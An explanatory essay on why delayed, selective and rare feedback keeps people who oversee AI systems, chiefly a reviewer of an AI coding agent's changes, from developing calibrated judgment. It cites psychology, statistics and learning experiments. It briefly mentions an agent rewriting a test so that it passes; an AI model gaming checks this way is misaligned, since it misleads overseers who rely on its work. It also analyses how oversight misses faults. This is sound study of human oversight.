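# Why slow feedback keeps people who oversee AI from developing reliable judgment

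## What expert intuition is and what feedback it needs

Human oversight of AI means assigning people, called overseers, to watch, review or approve what an AI system does, and giving them the power to stop or correct it when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) work through cases from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and measure the success of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

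An overseer with a long queue cannot work through every output from first principles, so they rely heavily on intuition, the feeling that one output is fine and another deserves a second look. Psychologists have studied for decades, mostly in occupations without AI, when such intuitions should be trusted. They concluded that it depends on what people see of the results of their earlier judgments. The intuition of AI overseers seems doubtful by that standard, because they often find out late, or never, whether something they approved was faulty.

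An engineer who reviews code changes from an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks on its own) approves each change or sends it back. To do this well by instinct, she has to learn which features of a change tend to go with faults, such as a test the agent has rewritten so that it passes, or an error the new code silently ignores. She can only learn this by finding out how changes turned out, and the wait varies widely. Automated tests give results within minutes. If a change breaks the payment page, customers complain the same afternoon. A slow memory leak may take weeks to bring a server down, and by then dozens of other changes have gone in and nobody is sure which one caused it. A security hole can go unnoticed for a year, or forever if no attacker finds it. The changes she sent back never run, so she doesn't learn whether she was right to reject them.

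### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who studied human problem solving, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both endorse this definition in their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. On this view, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill does the same kind of thing as a person who notices that a friend looks tired.

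The nurse example comes from a real study, in which researchers interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. By asking about specific incidents, the researchers identified a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So a person can know the right patterns without being able to list them. But someone who has learned no patterns, or the wrong ones, also gets quick answers without knowing the reasons for them.

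Kahneman and Klein came to the subject from opposing traditions. Klein's is naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people at work and tends to admire them. In his early research on commanders of firefighting crews, he and his colleagues expected the commanders to compare two options. They found that the commanders usually came up with only one, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed to work. Kahneman helped found the "heuristics and biases" tradition, which tends to expose experts' mistakes. One of its founding texts is Paul Meehl's 1954 monograph, which reviewed about 20 studies. Simple statistical formulas predicted more accurately than clinicians in almost every comparison, although the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had.

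The two men expected to disagree on many issues but agreed most of the time. They reasoned that if intuition is recognition, a person can develop skilled intuition only in an environment that offers valid cues, and only with an adequate opportunity to learn them.

Validity here means a stable relationship between identifiable cues and what happens afterwards. There are probably signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but probably no public signs of where a share price will go next, since traders would already have acted on them. An activity can involve chance and still have validity. Poker involves a lot of luck, yet good players reliably find the better bets. Where validity is near zero, as Kahneman and Klein think it is for long-range political forecasts, no amount of experience will help, because there is no stable relationship to learn.

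The second condition is that the learner has had what Kahneman and Klein call "prolonged practice and feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal". Firefighters don't meet this condition when they face a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding. Valid cues may well exist in such a building, but the crew has never had the chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein hold that where simple and valid cues exist, people will find them given enough experience and enough rapid feedback, unless the feedback is misleading.

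The engineer's problem is mostly with the second condition. Many faults in code leave traces in the text of the change, so valid cues exist for them. Others leave none that she can see, for instance when a change is correct in itself and breaks only because another team's service behaves oddly, and intuition can't catch those from the text alone. She can learn to catch the faults that do leave traces only if she hears about them in a usable form.

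### Why confidence does not show skill

Kahneman's own experience suggests that people can feel sure of their judgments even when they have no skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he had come to know each one and could tell how well he would do. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments had negligible validity, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He coined the phrase "illusion of validity" for this experience.

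The feedback in this story was accurate and it arrived, but it was a statistic about the whole set of judgments and did not change the feeling about the next candidate. An organisation that sends its overseers a quarterly error rate should not assume that it will change their instincts.

Kahneman and Klein explain why confidence misleads. An intuitive judgment usually comes to mind as a single response, and the person can't tell from the experience whether it came from a learned pattern or a crude shortcut. How sure a person feels often depends on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can produce a very firm belief. For example, an agent's change may come with a summary, comments and tests that all agree. Since the same agent wrote all of them, their agreement is weaker evidence than it feels. Kahneman and Klein conclude that an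 intuition should be judged by the validity of the environment and the person's history of learning that environment, not by the person's confidence.

Kahneman and Klein think that even skilled professionals usually have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are expert in some parts of their job and have no special skill in others. Auditors, for example, can be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less good at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. James Shanteau's review of expertise across occupations listed auditors, nurses and physicians among both the good performers and the poor ones.

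Feedback has a lot to do with where a professional's skill ends. Financial professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get ample confirmation of their short-term judgments, while the feedback from their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The confidence they gain from short-term judgments spreads to long-term ones. The code reviewer is in much the same position. Every day the test suite confirms her sense of which changes will build and run. It would be natural for her to feel just as sure about which changes are secure, even though she may have received feedback on that only two or three times in her career.

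Kahneman and Klein view fractionation somewhat differently. Klein considers the ability to notice an anomalous situation and slow down a mark of real expertise, and the experts he has studied seem to him less prone to overconfidence. Structural engineers and weather forecasters, for example, typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. But their fields have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, so the example supports the general rule. A sense for anomalies would also help an overseer only with faults that look unusual.

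### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth, a psychologist of judgment, introduced the field's most popular terms for learning environments in his book *Educating Intuition* (2001). He calls an environment kind when experience in it teaches true lessons and wicked when it teaches false ones or none. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells his best-known example, about a physician in a New York hospital in the early 20th century. The physician was known for diagnosing typhoid fever before the symptoms were plain. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue with his fingers before making his prediction. His predictions always came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

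He had plenty of practice and frequent, seemingly clear confirmation, all of which strengthened a false belief. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) explains why people absorb such lessons so easily. They pick up patterns and frequencies without effort or intention, simply by being present when things happen. They do not choose what they learn this way, and the process does not filter out unrepresentative experience.

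Hogarth also compares a meteorologist with an emergency physician, in a passage quoted in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015). The meteorologist gets accurate and timely feedback on her forecasts, and her forecasts do not change the weather. The physician sees how a patient responds in the next hour but rarely finds out what happens after that, because patients go home or move to another department. His treatment also changes the outcome he would have to learn from. An overseer resembles the physician in both respects, because an approval or a refusal is an action that determines which outcomes occur and can be observed.

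### Six ways in which experience can match the task

In their 2015 article, Hogarth and colleagues replace the simple pair of terms with a more exact comparison between the setting where a person learns (L) and the target setting where the person applies the lesson (T). They ask how the information in the two settings overlaps. Their running example is a personnel manager who chooses among job applicants by test score, having learned from past applicants how scores relate to job performance.

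Two of the six possible relations are kind. In Case A, the settings match completely and the test predicts performance perfectly. In Case B, they match except for random error, so higher scores tend to go with better work. The error may be large enough that the manager in Case B predicts worse than someone in a wicked environment, but the case is still kind because more experience tends to average out random errors. The other four cases contain systematic mismatches, so a larger sample may only make a person more confident in a wrong conclusion.

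In Case C, part of the relevant experience is missing. The manager hires only applicants who score above 10, and so never sees how the low scorers would have performed. Similarly, the code reviewer never sees how the changes she sends back would have worked. If an early accident made her refuse nearly all changes to the login code, she wouldn't learn from her work that most of them were harmless, even if they were. Hogarth and colleagues give a similar example, the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option that once went badly and so never get the experience that could correct their bad impression of it.

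Case D is the reverse, in which the learning setting contains things that have vanished from the target. The local university lowers its admission standards, the best candidates stop applying, and the manager does not notice that the pool has changed. In an AI example, suppose the reviewer's company starts to merge routine changes automatically and sends her only the intricate ones. Say that 900 of every 1,000 changes were routine, with 1% of them faulty, and the other 100 were intricate, with 11% faulty. From reviewing the whole mix, she learned that about 2% of changes are faulty (9 plus 11 in 1,000). The agent is the same, but 11% of the changes in her new queue are faulty, more than five times the rate she learned to expect.

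In Case E, the settings overlap, but each contains something the other lacks. The manager's new hires get excellent mentors and perform well because of it, which makes the test look better than it is. The same kind of thing happens to the reviewer if a second team quietly repairs faulty changes after she approves them. She sees a clean record and credits the agent, or herself. If the company then disbands that team, her instincts are suddenly wrong. The typhoid physician also fits this case, because he caused the outcomes that confirmed his judgment.

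Hogarth and colleagues also place most changing environments under Case E, except those whose changes people can learn to anticipate, such as the seasons. Gaube and colleagues list changes in a model's effectiveness over time as a prominent challenge for oversight. When a supplier replaces the model behind the coding agent, the agent will probably keep some of its usual faults, lose others and gain new ones. The exception for changes like the seasons does not help the reviewer much, because she can know from the release date when to distrust her habits but not what the new faults look like.

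In Case F the two settings share nothing. The manager judges applicants by their looks, which have no bearing on the work. A reviewer would be in the same position if she had come to trust changes with well-written summaries and the quality of a summary were unrelated to whether the code was sound. If the two were even modestly related, she would be in Case B, which is noisy but kind. Only data on a particular agent could show which case she is in.

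People seldom notice when what they have seen doesn't match what they now face. According to Hogarth and colleagues, they usually assume that it does. To correct for a mismatch, people must be aware of their own ignorance, and many may not be. Even those who know that observations are missing have no clear rule for filling them in. In the same job, the reviewer may also learn about build failures in a kind environment and about security holes in a wicked one, which partly explains why people can be expert at some parts of a job and not others.

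### How fast feedback has to be

None of the six cases mentions delay. In the 2015 article, an environment is wicked when feedback is "poor, misleading, or even missing", and kind when feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the right judgment. Hogarth had included speed in 2002, when he wrote that kind environments give "timely and veridical feedback" and that both accuracy and timeliness affect the quality of the intuitions people acquire. Kahneman and Klein also call for rapid feedback, but neither text gives a figure for how rapid it should be.

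Popular retellings merge these versions and state them more strongly. A programmer's blog post, *Kind and Wicked* (2024), credits Hogarth with the view that kind environments give feedback that is "immediate and accurate", and classes computer science as kind because compilers flag errors at once. That is fair for the errors that compilers catch, but the changes that give an overseer trouble compile without errors.

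The choice of definition matters in practice. Suppose a security team audits every change one year after approval and sends the reviewer a complete and correct report on each of her decisions. She works in a kind environment by the 2015 definition, but her feedback comes too late to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, so they would not expect her to develop skilled intuition. Experiments are needed to find out whether a long delay impairs learning when the feedback is otherwise good. The case of the typhoid physician shows that frequent feedback that seems clear is not enough to develop reliable judgment.

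### Calibration and detection

The claim that overseers cannot develop "calibrated instincts" combines two abilities, and a person can have one without the other. One is calibration, the agreement between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Suppose an engineer approves 100 changes and is 80% sure that each one is sound. She is calibrated at that level if 80 of them prove sound, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 60 do. A single outcome cannot show whether she is calibrated, because a calibrated person who says 80% should expect to be wrong one time in five. To find out, she needs the outcomes of many judgments and a record of how sure she was when she made each one.

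The other ability is telling faulty outputs from sound ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analysed oversight as a problem of signal detection, and Gaube and colleagues build the same idea into their framework. The overseer looks for cues that point to a problem and intervenes once the evidence seems strong enough. Each decision then ends in one of four ways. Here are invented figures for 1,000 code changes, 50 of them faulty:

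| | Faulty changes (50) | Sound changes (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer sends the change back | 40 hits | 95 false alarms |
| Engineer approves the change | 10 misses | 855 correct approvals |

She catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly stops 10% of the sound ones. A more nervous engineer with the same skill might catch 45 faults but raise many more false alarms. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell the two kinds of change apart, from response bias, which is how readily the person raises an alarm. A scare can shift an overseer's bias in a day without improving her sensitivity.

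The same figures show how calibration differs from detection. A reviewer who says she is 95% sure that each change is sound is perfectly calibrated, since 950 in 1,000 are, but she detects no faults. The engineer in the table detects many faults but could still be overconfident. If she feels 99.9% sure of each change she approves, she should expect about one fault among her 865 approvals, but there are ten. Her confidence is off by only about one percentage point, yet faults get past her more than ten times as often as she believes.

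Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available to the overseer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. Overseers monitor less well at the moment of decision when cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. Feedback on past outcomes is one of the things that help overseers interpret cues. A dashboard that shows the engineer every warning sign in real time therefore solves only part of her problem, because she still has to learn how much weight to give each one.

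For that, she would need to know how many of her decisions fell in each of the four cells of the table. Her mistakes are the misses and the false alarms. She learns of a miss only if the fault causes a visible problem and somebody traces it back to the change she approved. She learns of a false alarm only if someone later examines or runs the code she rejected.

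## How late, rare and missing outcomes distort what an overseer learns

The engineer who reviews an AI agent's code changes faces five separate obstacles to learning from her decisions. "Slow feedback" is a loose name for them, since a long wait is only one of the five. They do different kinds of damage, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Five obstacles to learning

Delay is the time between a decision and the news of its outcome. Delay alone doesn't remove information, so an engineer whose reports are late but complete eventually learns the same facts as a colleague who heard the same day. But she has to keep making decisions in the meantime with the habits she already has, and when the news comes she may not remember what she noticed about the change she approved or how sure she was. A long gap also makes it harder to connect the decision to its outcome. Einhorn and Hogarth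 (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgment and choice, note that closeness in time is an important cue when people infer that an action caused an outcome. If a change she approved in January causes a crash in June, the crash doesn't feel like a result of that change, as it would if it had come within an hour.

If only one change in 250 has a serious fault, even a reviewer with perfect feedback sees few examples to learn from, and fewer still of any one kind. A leaked password and a slow memory leak are both serious, but knowing the warning signs of one doesn't help her spot the other. Software testers face a similar problem before release, when they estimate how likely the next case is to reveal a failure they haven't yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a way to bound that probability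 from test results. It also points out that nobody can set a useful bound in advance, without data or assumptions, because a system could always have many failures that are each too rare to have turned up.

An overseer with selective feedback learns the outcomes of only some of her decisions, and those are not a fair sample. Changes she approves can fail without anyone noticing, and changes she sends back never run. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of gap in decisions about people. In the first, the outcome exists but nobody has seen it, like a security hole in live code, and a careful audit could find it. In the second, the outcome never happens, so the only way to learn it is to run the rejected change somewhere.

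Even when bad news arrives, an overseer may not be able to tell what caused it. Hogarth's emergency physician rarely learns how patients fare in the long run. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that such news would be ambiguous anyway, because later treatment and the patient's own behaviour affect the result. The cause is also hard to identify when a slow memory leak brings down a server after dozens of later changes. The engineer learns nothing from the failure if nobody traces it, and if somebody traces it to the wrong change, she learns something false and may spend the next year suspicious of a harmless pattern.

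Change in the system, such as a new model behind the agent, limits how long a lesson stays true.

### Why confidence can grow without skill

Theorists have studied selective feedback the most, because it can make people feel more skilled than they are. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, asked why people trust their own judgment so much when research had found it to be so poor. They studied judgments used to choose between actions, such as whom to hire. The person making the choice forms an overall impression of each case, acts on it, and later uses the outcomes to assess how good the impressions were.

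Each case then belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the decider accepted it and whether it would have turned out well. Here are invented figures for a manager who hires 200 of 1,000 applicants and has no skill at all, so that he might as well draw names from a hat:

| | Would do well (600) | Would do badly (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Hired (200) | 120 | 80 |
| Turned away (800) | 480 | 320 |

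To find out whether his judgment is any good, he has to compare the two rows. He would find that 60% of the people he hired do well and that 60% of those he turned away would have done well too. But he sees only the top row, where most people succeed, and he can easily take that as evidence of good judgment.

The success rate in the top row depends partly on the base rate, the share of all applicants who would do well. If 900 of the 1,000 were suitable, the same manager, still with no skill, would see 90% of his hires succeed. The rate also depends on the selection ratio, the share of applicants he accepts. If he has a little skill, hiring only his 20 favourites will tend to give him a higher success rate than hiring his top 500, although his skill is the same. If he has to fill 800 posts when only 600 applicants are suitable, he will see at least 200 failures even if his judgment is perfect.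 And if the firm trains its new hires well, some will succeed because being hired gave them that training. He can't separate these effects from his skill by looking at the top row alone.

Einhorn and Hogarth put these quantities into a formal model. They later wrote that they had found a wide range of conditions in which a person could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment. The model accounts for how important feedback is as well as how often it comes, so one disaster could outweigh many uneventful successes, and confidence need not always rise. Only experiments can check the model's assumptions about how people respond to what they see.

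The basic distortion doesn't depend on human psychology. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a toy case in which a statistical model decides whom to accept and then learns only from those it accepted. Every accepted case happens to succeed, so the model fits the data best when its one parameter is set to the most extreme value allowed.

An AI overseer usually has a much higher base rate and selection ratio than a hiring manager. Nearly all the agent's actions are sound, and she approves nearly all of them. If 99.6% are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.6% of the time, so perfect judgment would raise her success rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

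### A year of approvals

In an invented example, a reviewer judges 100 agent actions on each of 250 working days, or 25,000 a year. Of these, 100 are seriously faulty. She stops 40 and approves the other 60. Only 6 of those 60 cause a problem that somebody notices and traces back to her approval, so the surfacing rate, the share of approved faults that she learns of, is 10%.

| | What happened | What she sees |
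|---|---|---|
| Faults she stopped | 40 | 40 |
| Faults she approved | 60 | 6 |
| All faults | 100 | 46 |
| Share she caught | 40% | 87% |

She knows of 46 faults and caught 40 of them, so she reasonably believes that she catches 87%. In fact she misses more than she catches. In general, if she really catches a share c of the faults and a share v of her misses surface, she appears to catch c / (c + v(1 − c)). For a reviewer who catches some faults and misses others, this equals c only when v is 1.

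Her success rate is no more informative. If she stops only faulty actions, she approves 24,960, of which 6 visibly fail, so 99.98% of her approvals look fine. If she approved everything, 10 of the 100 faults would surface, and 99.96% would look fine. She stops 40 serious faults a year, but the only benefit she can see is 6 incidents instead of 10.

She would also struggle to notice if she got better. Suppose she learns to catch 80% of the faults, and her visible misses fall from an average of 6 a year to 2. But if the number varies by chance around an average of 6, she would see 2 or fewer in about one year in sixteen without any improvement.

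If the faults that do surface take 120 working days from her approval to appear, she will have made 12,000 more decisions by the time the first correction reaches her. About 48 of those decisions will have been on faulty actions, and at her usual rate she will have approved 29 of them.

The example makes her skill easier to judge than it would be in practice. It assumes that somebody confirms each stopped fault at once, so she knows all 40 of her catches were real, and it leaves out false alarms. It also assumes that faults arrive at a steady rate, her skill doesn't change, every missed fault is equally likely to surface, and people always trace a surfaced fault to the right approval. Real faults vary in how visible they are, so she might have a fair idea of how well she catches the more visible ones and almost no idea how well she catches the rest.

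The distortion gets worse if nobody checks the actions she stops. Suppose she also stops 1% of the sound actions, which is 249 a year. She now has 289 stops, of which 40 were right. If she counts every stop as a catch, she will think she caught 289 of 295 faults, or 98%. She gets no feedback showing that about six in seven of her stops were false alarms.

### What the record can and cannot reveal

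Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It arises when an earlier decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome, or "label". *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes an example from D'Amour's time as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a machine learning model could improve on its loan officers. If an officer had granted a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see which was right. But there was no repayment record for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have granted.

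*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as Y = Z × Y*, where Y* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if somebody observes it and 0 if not, and Y is the recorded outcome. If Y* is 1 for a faulty action, a recorded 0 can mean that the action was sound, or that it was faulty and nobody saw the fault. The lender at least knows which applicants he turned away, and therefore which outcomes are missing, but the code reviewer can't tell her sound approvals from the faulty ones nobody caught, because she sees no problem in either case.

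Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, illustrates it with work by Begg and Greenes from 1983. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, they never discover which sick patients the first test missed, so the first test seems better at finding disease than it is. The reviewer's 87% has the same source, because her stops get checked but her approvals get checked only if they go badly wrong.

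One way to correct for missing outcomes after the fact is to calculate the extremes they allow. D'Amour explains a method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing an AI system with human deciders. When only one group of deciders supplies the data, the method calculates the result twice, first assuming that every applicant whom the officers refused and the AI would have accepted would default, and then assuming that all of them would repay. The truth must lie between the two results, and the gap between them widens with the number of such applicants. For the reviewer, who has 24,954 approvals with no reported problems, the range is discouragingly wide. She caught 87% of the faults if all of those approvals were sound, but only 0.16% if all of them were faulty.

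To judge how many faults she catches, the overseer needs an estimate of how often her misses surface. She could have the same year, with 40 faults stopped and 6 surfaced misses, at very different levels of skill. If every miss surfaces, she catches 87% of faults. If one in ten surfaces, she missed 60 and catches 40%. If one in a hundred surfaces, she missed 600 and catches about 6%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* relies on two further assumptions to replace the range with a single estimate. First, among cases that look alike on the recorded facts, whether an outcome is missing must be unrelated to what the outcome is. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. Silent faults violate the first assumption, since they are missing from the record precisely because they caused no visible trouble, and faults that never surface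 violate the second.

The second condition can be restored deliberately, but doing so can be risky or take a lot of work. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses an automated gate that scores an AI system's possible actions and lets only the promising ones run. An action that the gate wrongly scores as poor may never run, so nothing ever corrects the score. The paper proposes guaranteeing each action some minimum chance of running. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a similar problem for a waiter who thinks he can tell who will tip well and gives those customers better service. They tip well, as he predicted, but perhaps only because of the service. He could find out by giving poor service to some of them and good service to some customers he expects to tip badly, but he will lose money if his judgment is sound. An overseer who let suspicious actions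 run to test her judgment would risk much greater harm. It is safer for her to run rejected changes on an isolated copy of the system and have someone audit a random sample of her approvals. The audit takes a lot of work, however, because only one approval in 416 is faulty in the example, so an auditor would have to examine over 4,000 of them to find ten faults.

### How much a clean record proves

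If a thousand approvals go by without trouble, it seems fair to conclude that the agent rarely makes serious mistakes. By the rule of three, after n cases without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule assumes that failures are independent and that each case fails with the same probability p, so the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for the reliability of AI agents, uses the rule to plan its experiments. To claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs, the benchmark needs a few hundred runs without damage in each condition.

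Even one failure during testing greatly increases the number of runs needed to show that a system rarely fails. *CORE-RL* (2026), which assesses control programs trained by trial and error, calculates how many runs are needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. It takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, and 105 if two fail.

These calculations assume that the tester sees every failure. A reviewer sees only a share v of hers, so her visible failures occur at the rate p × v. The rule of three applies to that product, which makes the bound on the real rate 3/(nv). If every fault surfaced, 1,000 clean approvals would show that no more than about 0.3% of approved actions are faulty. If only 10% of faults surface, the real rate could be as high as about 3%, or 30 faulty actions in the thousand. She would need 10,000 clean approvals to support the 0.3% claim.

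The reviewer in the example approves about 1,000 actions every two weeks, of which 2.4 on average are seriously faulty. If 10% of these faults surface, then in nearly four out of five two-week periods, none of the reviewer's approvals will ever visibly fail. If every fault surfaced, this would be true of fewer than one period in ten.

Delay also shrinks n. An approval counts as clean only once enough time has passed for a fault to appear. If faults take 120 working days to surface, her most recent 12,000 approvals can't yet count toward n, even if no faults have been found in them.

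The bound is only as reliable as the value of v, which she has to get from somewhere other than her own record. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical limits on the risk from AI agents hold only under assumptions about the model and about how test results carry over to real use, and that the audits do not test those assumptions.

### Which obstacle does the most damage

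To compare the obstacles, we start with the same reviewer getting perfect feedback, then introduce one obstacle at a time. She catches 40% of faults in every case. The table shows how many misses she learns of in her first year and what share of faults she would think she had caught.

| What goes wrong | Misses she learns of in year 1 | Apparent catch rate, year 1 | Apparent catch rate, later years |
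|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| News takes 120 working days | 31 | 56% | 40% |
| Only 10 faults a year instead of 100 | 6 | 40% | 40% |
| Nobody can trace half of the failures | 30 | 57% | 57% |
| Only 10% of missed faults surface | 6 | 87% | 87% |

Delay alone makes her overrate herself at first, because she hears of no misses for the first 120 days. Then reports start to arrive. From the second year she gets 60 a year like anyone else, each about a decision she made some months earlier, so her estimate settles at the true figure.

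Whether faults are rare or are common but seldom surface, she learns of 6 misses a year. Over time, though, the two cases have very different effects. When faults are rare, she has 4 catches a year to set against those 6 misses. Her estimate of her skill will vary a lot from year to year, but after ten years it is based on about 100 faults and is fairly accurate. When faults are common but seldom surface, she has 400 catches and 60 known misses after ten years. The larger record makes her more confident in an estimated catch rate that is more than twice her true one.

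For the same reason, pooling experience helps with rare faults but not with missing outcomes. Larrick and Feiler point out that groups can learn from a wider range of cases than any individual meets. Twenty reviewers who shared their incident reports would each see 120 surfaced misses a year instead of 6. But they would also see 800 catches, so the apparent catch rate would still be 87%.

When nobody can trace a failure, the effect is the same as a lower surfacing rate. Tracing failures to the wrong action can make an overseer worse at detecting faults while leaving her calibration good. Suppose all 60 misses come to light, but the team blames a sound action for 20 of them. She would count 60 misses and correctly conclude that she catches 40% of faults, but a third of the lessons she took from those misses about what a fault looks like would be wrong.

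Changes to the system do most of their harm when feedback is also delayed. Suppose the supplier replaces the model every 125 working days. With prompt and complete feedback, the overseer learns of 30 misses for each version, nearly all while that version is still in use. With a delay of 120 days, she learns of only the misses from a version's first five days while it is still in use, which is about one miss per version. The reports on the other 29 arrive when she is already reviewing its successor, and they help her judge the new model only to the extent that it repeats the old one's faults. If, in addition, only 10% of her misses ever surface, she can expect one report on the current model about every four years.

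## Laboratory experiments on delayed, partial and rare feedback

The worked example assumes that a late report teaches the reviewer as much as a prompt one. Under that assumption, delay alone is a mild problem, because her estimate of her own skill settles at the true figure once the late reports start to arrive. Psychologists have tested the assumption, and whether it holds depends heavily on the task. A wait of a few seconds can stop people from learning one kind of pattern, yet students who get corrections days late often remember facts just as well.

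### Rules and patterns

The harm from delay is clearest in experiments on category learning, in which people sort pictures into two groups, A and B, by trial and error. The pictures might be dot-filled rectangles that vary in size and in how tightly the dots are packed. In a rule-based task, small rectangles belong to A and large ones to B, and people who learn this rule can state it. In an information-integration task, a rectangle belongs to A if its dots are dense relative to its size. Size and density have no common unit, so that boundary is hard to turn into a usable rule, and people have to get a feel for it.

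Getting a feel for a boundary is close to what an experienced reviewer calls instinct. She may sense a problem with a code change from its length, the number of files it changes and how far it strays from the request, taken together, even if none of these would worry her alone.

In 2003, Maddox, Ashby and Bohil compared the two kinds of learning with feedback delayed by half a second and by 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds. During the delay, the screen showed a mask, a picture meant to erase any lingering image of the item. With a half-second delay, people steadily improved at the information-integration task. With the longer delays, they essentially did not learn it, according to Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*. Delays of up to 10 seconds did not significantly slow people who were learning a simple rule.

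The experimenters expected this because of the COVIS theory, which holds that people have two learning systems. A verbal system tests rules that a person can state, and a procedural system links what the person sees directly to a response. When someone presses a key, the brain cells that connected the picture to that response stay active for a few seconds. If the answer was right, a burst of dopamine strengthens whichever connections are still active. The burst peaks about half a second after the feedback and fades within two or three seconds. If the feedback comes too late, no connections are still active for the dopamine to strengthen. People can still learn a rule from delayed feedback because they can keep it in mind while they wait.

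Even a fraction of a second's delay in feedback seems to affect learning. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* simulates two experiments from 2013, in which people learned best when feedback came after half a second and less well when it came immediately or after a full second. They also learned less well when the delay varied a lot than when it was nearly constant.

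In *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2014) tested a different kind of delay, in which people sorted six items in a row before getting any feedback. They then heard a high tone for each correct answer, followed by a low tone for each wrong one. This left rule learning intact but eliminated information-integration learning. People who could no longer learn the pattern fell back on simple rules that suited the task poorly. If overseers do the same, a reviewer who gets late feedback would still form opinions about what a bad change looks like, but these would be cruder than the real pattern, such as "long changes are risky".

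The tones were sorted as well as delayed, so a person who heard four high and two low could not tell which two items they had got wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm the delay or the sorting does alone. The 2003 experiment avoids this problem, because each piece of feedback followed its own item.

### Brain systems for prompt and late feedback

Foerde and Shohamy (2011) looked for the two kinds of learning in the brain. People learned by trial and error which items go together, with feedback either immediate or delayed by several seconds. In healthy people, immediate feedback mainly activated the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to reward, and delayed feedback mainly activated the hippocampus, which is important for remembering particular events. *Instrumental learning in social interactions* adds that the healthy participants remembered the feedback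 events better when feedback was delayed.

Studies of patients with brain damage provide stronger evidence that learning from feedback depends on these regions. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages the striatum, had trouble learning from immediate feedback but not from delayed feedback. *The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback* describes the reverse pattern in amnesic patients with presumed damage around the hippocampus, who learned from immediate feedback but had trouble when it was delayed.

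These results suggest that delay changes how people learn, not just how much. Someone who gets late feedback can still learn by remembering the episode, but remembering that a particular change caused an outage is different from quickly sensing that a new change is wrong.

The division is less clear in later work. *Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning*, a study of children, linked the size of the striatum to learning from both immediate and delayed feedback. A recent summary in *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* concludes that the two systems share some mechanisms and may be only partly separate.

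### Is it instinct that suffers, or anything difficult?

Critics of COVIS think delay simply does more harm to harder tasks. The rule in the 2014 experiment involved one feature and the pattern involved two, so the comparison was arguably unfair. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019) therefore added a two-feature rule, in which short, upright lines belong to A and all other lines to B. People can state this rule easily, but deferred feedback hurt those learning it as much as it hurt those learning the information-integration pattern.

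They had also switched from dotted rectangles to plain lines. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) checked whether this change mattered by rerunning both versions in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*. In each of five experiments, 84 to 87 British university students sorted 600 items each and got feedback either after every item or after every six. The table shows accuracy over the last 100 items in four of the comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

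| What people had to learn | Feedback after each item | Feedback after every six |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature rule, dotted rectangles | 85% | 84% |
| Two-feature rule, dotted rectangles | 75% | 72% |
| Two-feature rule, lines | 82% | 74% |
| Information-integration pattern, dotted rectangles | 82% | 71% |

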